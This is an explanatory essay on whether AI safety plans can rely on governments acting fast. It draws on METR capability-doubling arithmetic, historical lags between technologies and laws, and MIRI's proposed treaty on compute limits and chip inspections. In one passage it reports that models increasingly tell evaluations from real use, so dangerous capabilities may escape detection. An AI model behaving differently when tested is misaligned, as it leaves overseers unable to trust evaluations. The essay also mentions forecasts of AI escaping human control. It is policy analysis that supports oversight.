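# How far AI safety plans depend on governments acting quickly and competently

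## What an AI safety plan asks of a government

An AI safety plan is a proposal for keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some plans concern only what engineers do inside a company. Many others give governments part of the job, such as capping the size of models by treaty or requiring a regulator's approval for each release. Whether such a treaty or regulator works depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as how long a legislature takes to pass a law and whether an agency can hire people who understand what it regulates.

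An AI safety plan might say that "if the model shows dangerous capabilities, the government halts the training run", meaning the weeks or months of computation in which a developer produces a model. To do this, somebody in government has to know that the run is happening and in which data centres. Somebody has to test the model, or an earlier version of it, and get the results to an official who can understand them. That official needs the legal power to order a private company to stop, and the company may challenge the order in court the same day. If the company says it has complied, inspectors need a way to confirm that the chips are idle and that the same run isn't continuing under another name. The order then has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, which may be longer than the officials who issued it stay in office. Governments already stop drug trials and ground aircraft, but they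 rely on agencies, statutes and inspectors that took decades to build, and the plan assumes that the equivalent exists for AI.

### Capacity and will

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which takes staff, expertise, money, information and legal power. Political will is the readiness of people in office to make those decisions and accept the consequences. A legislature may have the will to pass a strict law but leave the agency responsible for applying it without a single engineer. A government may also have a good technical office whose alarming results no minister wants to act on.

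In the United States, the technical office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025. CAISI's tests provide information, which is one ingredient of state capacity, but a bad result does not by itself stop a release. Someone must have the legal power to stop it and be willing to use that power.

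A government's will to act can grow faster than its capacity. A frightening incident can create political will within days, but training inspectors takes longer. Someone who expects governments to act "once people see the danger" could therefore be right about political will, and the plan could still fail because governments lack the capacity to carry it out.

### Five steps, all of them necessary

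To carry out a plan like the one above, a government has to get through five steps:

1. Detect the problem, early enough for a response to matter.
2. Decide on a response, usually with incomplete evidence and over somebody's objections.
3. Obtain legal power. This may mean a new law. It may also mean finding a standing authority, a legal power that already exists and that officials can use without one.
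4. Build the means to carry out the decision: staff, tests, technical rules, access to the data centres.
5. Enforce the decision against resistance, including lawsuits and a change of government.

Even the first step, finding out how dangerous a model is, is difficult. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had unusual access to the developer Anthropic, including a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, and a government without that access would have had less evidence. Testing is also getting less reliable.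 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The steps are conjunctive, meaning that the plan works only if every one of them succeeds. Suppose each succeeds on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Those are respectable odds for a government. The chance that all five succeed is nonetheless

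$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or about one in three. To get the whole chain up to 80%, each step would need a probability of about 96%.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, and the true joint probability could be higher or lower than 33%. A competent agency is better at both noticing trouble and enforcing rules, and a widely reported disaster speeds up both the decision and the vote. Such correlations raise the joint probability, up to 80% if the steps all succeed or fail together. But success at one step can also make a later one less likely. For example, officials might rush out an emergency order based on a doubtful reading of an old statute, get through steps two and three in a week, and then lose in court. If all we know is that each of the five steps has a 0.8 chance of success, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. If 0.8 is instead the chance of each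 step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the joint probability is 33% whether or not the steps are independent. That conditional chance is probably the more useful one to estimate.

One fair objection to this arithmetic is that anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing the process into enough steps. Governments can also try again. A ministry that loses in court can come back with a better law, and the first failure defeats the plan only because the steps must be completed on time. Some plans also don't need all five steps. Where a suitable standing authority exists, step three is largely done, and four steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a 41% chance of success.

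### The question most proposals skip

Few governance proposals list conditions like these, so readers have to identify them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents a method for doing so. It defines an assumption as a condition that a proposal presumes to be true. The analyst first breaks a proposal into four parts: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. The analyst then checks whether the parts fit together, for example whether the named actor can use the named tool. Next, the analyst sorts the assumptions by what they concern: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight; who gets tasks and whether they can do them; and whether the proposed tools would achieve the aim.

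CSET's team applied this to five American proposals, one each from industry, civil society, academia, a state government and the federal government. The civil society proposal, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, calls for Congress to write rules on the use of AI, the Federal Trade Commission to restructure markets where competition fails, and independent auditors to get full access to models and data. It therefore depends on Congress legislating, the commission having the staff for a long fight, and there being enough qualified auditors. The industry example, OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk, gave work to an internal "Superalignment" team that the company has since disbanded, which shows that a plan also depends on the body in the "who" column continuing to exist.

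Most of the five proposals depended on skilled people, but they differed on which techniques reduce risk. Narayanan and colleagues argue that shared assumptions deserve attention first, because investing in them keeps several policies possible and whole frameworks could fail if they prove wrong. The CSET team left out the question of when to govern because proposals rarely specified the order of their measures. That omission matters because, as the same team observes, companies release new capabilities faster than policymakers can react.

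### Measuring speed and quality

Two intervals describe most of the timing that is missing from these plans. Shock-to-law time is the time from the event or invention that raises a problem to the law that addresses it. Law-to-enforcement time runs from the law's passage to the first day on which officials can enforce it in practice. A plan that needs a new law has to wait out both, and for earlier technologies the first interval alone has often lasted years. AI is advancing faster than that. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If that pace continued, there would be three such advances in the time it took to make a three-year law.

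Passing a law quickly does not help if the law is bad, so an assessment should consider three criteria of quality alongside the two intervals: whether the law addressed the actual problem, whether officials could carry it out, and whether it lasted. The first is hard to meet with AI. A legislature might, for instance, regulate models by training compute, the amount of computing power used to train them. But Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so developers could obey a compute limit while the danger grew through those techniques. A law that makes release conditional on a safety test fails the second criterion if nobody can build a test that models cannot detect. A law fails the third if legislators repeal it, a court strikes it down, or a new administration quietly neglects it.

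Acting quickly can also make it harder to act well. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed to those risks. Durable laws are therefore not always better, since a mistaken law does more harm the longer it lasts.

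### What a delay costs in AI progress

If some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and a government takes *L* months to respond, then *L/d* doublings pass in the meantime and the measure grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

The most widely used measure for this purpose is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Testers work out how long skilled humans take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, they then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success on a task from the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works or can be left alone.

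In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, and about 196 days over the whole record, which goes back to 2019. The formula then gives:

| Government delay | Doublings at 131 days | Growth in task length | Doublings at 196 days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
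| 1 year | 2.8 | 7 times | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 48 times | 3.7 | 13 times |
| 3 years | 8.4 | 330 times | 5.6 | 48 times |

Suppose legislators design a bill for models that can manage two-hour tasks, and officials can first enforce it two years later. At the faster rate, they will be applying it to models that can manage tasks of nearly a hundred hours. At the slower rate, the same change would take three years.

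The doubling time seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the count of doublings needs only *d*. However, one doubling may not be as big a step as the next. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, difficulty rises more or less steadily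 with each doubling, so the formula suits current models better than it suited those of a few years ago.

The bigger worry is what the tasks leave out. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success takes judgment. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than the ones those companies see in practice. A factor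 of 33 is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, real work would reach the benchmarks' current level in under two years at 131 days per doubling, which is less time than many laws take. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is a bigger problem for the formula because it means that *d* for real work is longer than METR's figure.

### Whether the pace is changing

The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but there are signs that it is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models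 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively credits about 80% of the acceleration to AI's own help with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within the next year.

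Using figures from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the time horizon for real work there, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This finding and METR's estimate for Anthropic can both be true, because they concern different companies and different kinds of work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a company's everyday work is messier.

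If a doubled pace carried over to time horizons (a rough translation, since METR measured something else at Anthropic), *d* would fall to about 65 days, and a one-year government delay would span 5.6 doublings instead of 2.8. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would span 3.9. Officials are badly placed to find out which figure is right, because the public's knowledge of the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

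## How long legislatures have taken to respond to new technologies

More than a century of legislation provides evidence of how long governments take to respond to new technologies, which a doubling time for AI doesn't measure. The table covers eight American cases and one British one, and dates each law from its signature or royal assent.

| Start of the clock | Law | Time | Draft already waiting? |
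|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 20 May 1926 | 22 years 5 months | Yes, the Senate passed a bill in 1922 |
| Ford's Model T, October 1908 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 9 September 1966 | 57 years 11 months | Partly: committee hearings since 1956, but the bill was new |
| Telephone hacking, mid-1960s | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 16 October 1986 | About 20 years | Yes, from 1977 |
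| Facebook's launch, February 2004 | No comprehensive federal privacy law by late September 2026 | Over 22 years | Yes, several |
| *Titanic* sinks, 15 April 1912 | Radio Act, 13 August 1912 | 120 days | Yes, from December 1911 |
| Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | About 8 months | Yes, from 1933 |
| Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany, November 1961 | Drug Amendments, 10 October 1962 | About 10 months | Yes, from April 1961 |
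| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 360 days | Yes, but Congress passed a rival bill |
| First IVF birth, July 1978 (Britain) | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1 November 1990 | 12 years 3 months | No, a committee wrote the blueprint in 1984 |

### The slow cases

Crashes were frequent in early American aviation, first at exhibitions and then among the barnstormers who toured the country in the 1920s selling rides and stunts. Industry leaders asked for federal safety standards because they thought the public would not trust aeroplanes without them. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. Congress acted only after a board appointed by President Coolidge favoured regulation. The 1926 act addressed the crashes by requiring licences for pilots and aircraft, and the Commerce Department had its first regulations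 in force by the end of that year. Congress replaced the act in 1938, after fatal crashes had drawn attention to the awkwardness of having one department both run the airways and investigate the accidents on them.

With cars, the length of the lag depends on what counts as a response. Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901, before the Model T existed, and for decades states regulated drivers and roads, but no national law regulated the design of cars. By 1966 crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers, came out in November 1965, and a federal act regulating car design followed ten months later. The act is still in force, and most of its first standards applied to cars built from January 1968, but carrying it out proved difficult. The new regulator proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, yet airbags did not become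 compulsory in all new passenger cars until the 1998 model year.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came late, and its scope became unclear as computers spread. Hobbyists had been making free telephone calls with home-built tone devices since the 1960s, but Congress did not pass its first computer crime statute until 1984, and expanded it two years later. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the act's later history. The 1986 act was meant for skilled intruders who break into government or financial systems, and it made it a crime to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which came to mean practically any machine on the internet. Employers and prosecutors could then argue that someone who broke a workplace computer policy, for instance by checking personal email, had broken a federal anti-hacking law. Courts disagreed about this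 for years, until the Supreme Court settled it in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The act is still in force, but for much of its life it was unclear what it prohibited.

Congress still had not passed a comprehensive federal law on social media privacy in September 2026, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*. A privacy specialist she interviewed called the chance of one before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Congress had considered major bills in 2022, 2024 and 2026, but members disagreed over preemption, meaning whether a federal law should override state laws on the same matter. There were 22 such state laws by June 2026, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026), and lawmakers from states with strong rules did not want a weaker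 national standard. The longer Congress waits, the more state laws this dispute involves. The House passed a narrower bill on children's online safety in June, but it faced a competing Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

### The fast cases

The Radio Act is the fastest law in the table. Senators opened hearings on the *Titanic* on 19 April 1912, four days after the sinking, to question survivors before they left New York, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Titanic* (2023). The bill was introduced on 11 December 1911, four months before the ship sailed, according to earlyradiohistory.us, although the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912*, a US government history page, presents the act as a response to the disaster. The Navy and other departments had wanted federal control of radio since at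 least 1908, when the Senate failed to ratify an international radio convention. Commercial and amateur operators had opposed them with the help of a sympathetic Congress, as Howeth (1963) recounts in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. The sinking helped to break this deadlock, but officials had already spent years defining the problem.

The Radio Act of 1912 responded to the Navy's long-standing complaint that other transmitters drowned out emergency calls. It required transmitters to have licences and tried to prevent this interference. Congress passed a separate law that July to address the most painful radio failure of the night the *Titanic* sank, when the only operator on a nearby ship, the *Californian*, had gone to bed. That law required a constant radio watch. The Radio Act gave the Commerce Secretary too little power. Courts held in 1923 that he could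 not refuse a licence, and in 1926 that he could not hold a station to its assigned wavelength. Broadcasters then used whatever wavelengths they liked until Congress passed a new act in 1927.

The 1938 drug law was a much better response. In the autumn of 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide made with the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol, and more than a hundred people died. No law required the company to test it first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because it was sold as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, but it did not require manufacturers to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them, which would have prevented these deaths. Legislators added that requirement. It took effect on the day Roosevelt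 signed the act, and the FDA already had inspectors and chemists to apply it. American law has required premarket review of new drugs ever since.

The FDA's review of new drugs kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, from general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, would not approve it on the evidence the company supplied. Existing law had therefore mostly averted the disaster at home before Congress amended it in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his 1961 bill was largely about prices and competition. The bill was losing support until a newspaper reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The law that passed in October dropped most of the price measures. It required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide. It also tightened control of drug trials, a change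 closely related to the thalidomide case because the company had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as "trials". The law has lasted, but it gave the FDA a great deal of work. The agency began reviewing some 4,000 older drugs for effectiveness in 1966 and was still reviewing them in the 1980s.

Within two months of Hiroshima, friendly legislators introduced a bill on atomic energy drafted by the War Department. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the role the bill gave the military, and Congress eventually passed a different one that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission could work from its first day, 1 January 1947, because it inherited the wartime project's factories and staff. But the act's secrecy rules cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, and no domestic law could stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in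 1949. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors. The case is an odd precedent for AI, since the US government already owned the technology it was regulating.

A draft bill seems to speed up legislation only when a shock also weakens the opposition to it. All four fast laws drew on existing drafts, but bills on aviation, hacking and privacy also sat in Congress for years. Even after a shock, legislators may have to add the most important clause to the draft, as they did in 1938.

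Even when legislatures acted quickly, AI could advance substantially in the time they took. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can manage doubles every 131 days. It would nearly double in the 120 days that the Radio Act took (0.9 doublings) and grow more than sixfold in the 360 days that the Atomic Energy Act took (2.7 doublings). Enforcement sometimes added a further delay after a law passed, with none for the 1938 safety clause, five months for the atomic commission and about sixteen months for car standards.

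### A law made before anything went wrong

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF produces embryos outside the body, and no British law covered their use in research. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It reported in July 1984 and recommended that a statutory authority license all such research and that keeping a research embryo alive beyond 14 days be a crime. The first trace of the body's axis appears at about 14 days. The limit was also easy to apply, because researchers and inspectors only had to count days.

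The act came more than six years after the report. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned all embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. That same year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit without any legal power. Scientists and patients' groups used the delay to argue for allowing research. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it under licence, and the new authority began licensing in August 1991.

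By the three tests this may be the best law in the table. It dealt with the question people were worried about, and officials took over a system that was already running. The 14-day limit also outlasted decades of scientific progress, partly because no laboratory came close to it until 2016. But the act defined an embryo by fertilisation, and in November 2001 a court ruled that it therefore did not cover embryos made by cloning. Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days later.

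Advocates of early AI regulation can reasonably take encouragement from the Warnock report, but the conditions were favorable. Few clinics and laboratories did this work, and most depended on public money or professional approval, so they had reason to obey a voluntary body. More importantly, the technology barely approached the limit while Parliament debated. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled 17 times between the report and the act.

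### Lag, delay and the pacing problem

In a set of notes from June 2013, the independent writer Gwern Branwen tried to estimate how long governments take to respond to new technologies, with AI in mind. The notes distinguish regulatory delay from regulatory lag, which people often confuse. *Regulatory delay* is the time between a technology becoming feasible and regulators giving the permission it needs, as with a new drug. *Regulatory lag* is the time between a technology becoming feasible and the first rules made in reaction to it. Software needs no permission, so it is subject to lag rather than delay.

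Branwen found almost no research on regulatory lag. Most of it concerned price-setting in regulated industries, such as a 1979 study which found that car insurance price changes took 21 months in American states that regulated them and 11 months in those that did not. Branwen therefore collected individual cases. Hacking went decades without serious enforcement. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, became possible around 1998. Congress had passed no law on it by 2013, although the securities regulator had used its existing powers to order trading pauses soon after the market crash of May 2010. For self-driving cars, Branwen counted six years from the 2005 desert race that proved the concept to Nevada's 2011 law. The self-driving case fits poorly with the others because Google lobbied for the Nevada law as a form of permission.

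Branwen concluded from these cases that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles, and applied this to AI "takeoff", the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject usually call a takeoff fast if it lasts days or months, too short for anyone to intervene. Branwen argued that a takeoff lasting half a decade or more could also escape meaningful political control, "especially if it avoids any obvious mistakes", and so would be fast in the sense that matters. A handful of hand-picked cases cannot establish a figure like five years, but the qualification about mistakes is well supported. Every law in the table that took less than a year followed an event that nobody could ignore. If an AI system caused no such event, governments would respond on the slower timescale of political cycles.

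Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than law can. Dickinson reviews the literature on this problem. One strand, which goes back to the law professor Thomas McGarity in 1992, concerns "ossification", the accumulation of required analyses, reviews and expected lawsuits that makes American agencies slow to write or change rules. The pacing problem therefore comes from slow rulemaking as well as fast technology, and rulemaking would still be slow if technology stood still. Drafting laws in general terms is a common remedy, but it does not always prevent disputes. Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, yet home video recorders and later streaming still led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

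The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes some regulatory lag as planned, because regulators want to understand an invention before they set rules for it. This works when they have enough time. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* notes that the spindle, a hallmark of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, and argues that such slow spread used to give regulation a chance to catch up.

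### How long AI measures take in Congress

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Several of the enacted documents took over a year to go from proposal to law. The longest it cites took 664 days. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about five times in that period, a 34-fold increase.

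Two of these measures took more than a year to pass even though no AI company had reason to fight them. The 664-day example is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and mentions AI as a possible topic. The other, at 445 days, provides AI training for government purchasing staff. A bill that put binding duties on developers would presumably meet more resistance, though it would also get more attention from party leaders, who can move a bill quickly when they want to. The count starts when a measure is proposed, so it leaves out the time somebody took to notice the problem and write a bill. It also excludes bills that never passed.

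Few documents in the same data address in detail the problems that safety plans are about. A language model classified 38 documents as mentioning AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and ten of those set out measures in some detail. Nine mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting, and one of those went into detail. The archive that Hung and colleagues used leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, and it counts a minor clause the same as a major executive order, so thin coverage here does not prove that a risk is ungoverned.

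### How much the dates can bear

Nearly every interval in the table would change with a different starting point. The Radio Act would be one of the slow cases if the clock started with the founding of Marconi's company in 1897, since it passed fifteen years later. The car safety law passed ten months after Nader's book was published, so counting from the book would make it one of the fast ones. Most of these laws took more than ten years from the invention, but several took less than a year from the shock that finally moved legislators. An AI safety plan that assumes a ten-month response therefore also assumes that something will go badly wrong with AI, publicly and early enough for a law passed ten months later to be in time.

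The sample is also biased, since people remember the *Titanic* and sulfanilamide partly because laws followed. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate within four weeks, but more than eight years later the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A fair estimate of how fast governments respond to shocks would have to include all the scandals that led to a hearing but no law, and nobody seems to have compiled that list. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong post, counts the lag between new AI capabilities and legislation among the most consequential unknowns in the field.

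Most of these cases are also American, and American bills have to get past two chambers and a president. Other countries have sometimes been quicker. Britain passed its first law on flying in 1911, fifteen years before the United States. But the United States was faster to respond to thalidomide, which harmed people in several countries. It had a new law in under a year, even though the drug did relatively little harm there. Britain did not pass its Medicines Act until 1968, and West Germany, where the drug was invented and did the most damage, adopted a full system of drug approval only in 1976. Kefauver's bill and an existing regulator probably explain more of the difference than the constitution does. The EU's AI law took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force, which is between the extremes. Some laws passed in financial and security crises have been faster than anything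 in the table.

### The case for being slow

Dickinson argues that a legislature that moves too soon is a greater danger than one that moves too late. He gives a history of overreaction. Church and Crown responded to the printing press with censorship and licences for printers. In 1954 a panic about comic books and juvenile crime led to Senate hearings, and the frightened industry adopted a code that constrained its artists for decades. Dickinson attributes this pattern to the fact that legislators cannot know how a new technology will develop, while the largest companies have the knowledge and the motive to shape the rules in their own favour. *The 'Old AI'*, a study of early electricity regulation, similarly found that accidents created opportunities for private interests as well as for people concerned with safety.

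Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as negligence, fraud and product liability, and let courts apply it to new facts as they arise. A broad standard like "reasonable care" leaves the details to a judge who can see what happened, whereas a specific rule fixes them in advance. He also argues against counting the drug laws as successes. FDA staff have reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug they approve are visible, while the people who die waiting for a good one are not. The three quality tests do not measure this kind of harm, because a law can address a real problem, work as intended and last for decades, and still prevent more good than harm.

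He prefers courts to legislation, but the embryo research law supports his argument more than he might expect. If Parliament had acted quickly in 1985, it would probably have banned the research. Instead, five years of argument produced a law that both scientists and the public could accept. His example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act helps him less. Congress wrote the faulty wording, but the courts took until 2021 to settle what it meant.

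His examples also come mostly from print and other media, where the feared harm was vague and society could change its mind later. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt and can show who did it. That is tolerable for a defamatory chatbot, but much less so for the harms that most AI safety plans are meant to prevent, which may be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse. General law was also available in 1937, when more than a hundred people died after taking the sulfanilamide elixir. It let the government prosecute the manufacturer for misbranding after those deaths, and the company paid a fine of $26,100.

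## Treaties to pause or slow large AI training runs

Proposals for a long pause in AI training usually call for a treaty, because a country that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, also put the American lead at about six months in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Congress has usually taken longer than six months to pass a law, even after a disaster.

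### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, think learning how could take decades.

The draft mainly limits training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to reviewers, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before the run began. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum, or $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. People could keep using existing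 models, but developers could not give them more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training.

Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, which have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. The agreement would therefore also prohibit some research, including work on such methods and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this unfortunate but necessary. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

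The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that would act only by consensus. Other powerful states might join the council later. Under it, a technical body would oversee inspections, and that body's director could tighten the limits at once if waiting was dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Once the agreement existed, its rules could therefore keep up with the technology far better than most laws do. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. A government that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

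### Finding the chips

The agreement would allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored buildings. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The number comes from how long a small group of chips would need to break the rules. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so *N* of them running at full speed would reach the training limit in

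$$\frac{10^{24}}{N \times 10^{15}} = \frac{10^{9}}{N}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is about two years for 16 chips. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to set deadlines for governments to find existing chips, starting with the largest groups:

| Group size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
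| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Real training runs use chips at well below full speed, so governments would have somewhat longer than this. Owners would have to declare their chips, and officials would check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their cooling equipment, waste heat and power lines. Inspectors would visit any site that used a suspicious amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters, in case it housed a secret data centre. To find smaller groups of chips, governments would rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and offers to buy the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres.

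Before the agreement takes effect on Day 1 of this timetable, governments would already be monitoring groups of more than 1,000 chips, and would have trained staff and prepared buildings to receive the chips that had to move. Scher and colleagues describe six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin research on verification. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems, and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth, the full agreement takes effect. In the fifth, the world uses the time to solve the safety problems, and in the sixth, it builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages, present the sequence as hypothetical, and admit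 that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

Waiting for that will to appear makes the agreement harder to enforce. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, then after *L* years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP achieves what today takes

$$10^{24} \times 3^{L}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

After three years, the factor is 27. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips by that factor, from 16 to less than one. That would mean looking for single chips in offices and homes. MIRI set its limits cautiously, so there may be some slack, but nobody knows how much.

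### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the resulting AI. Its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on July 9, 2026. In its announcement, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario describes, year by year, how governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040.

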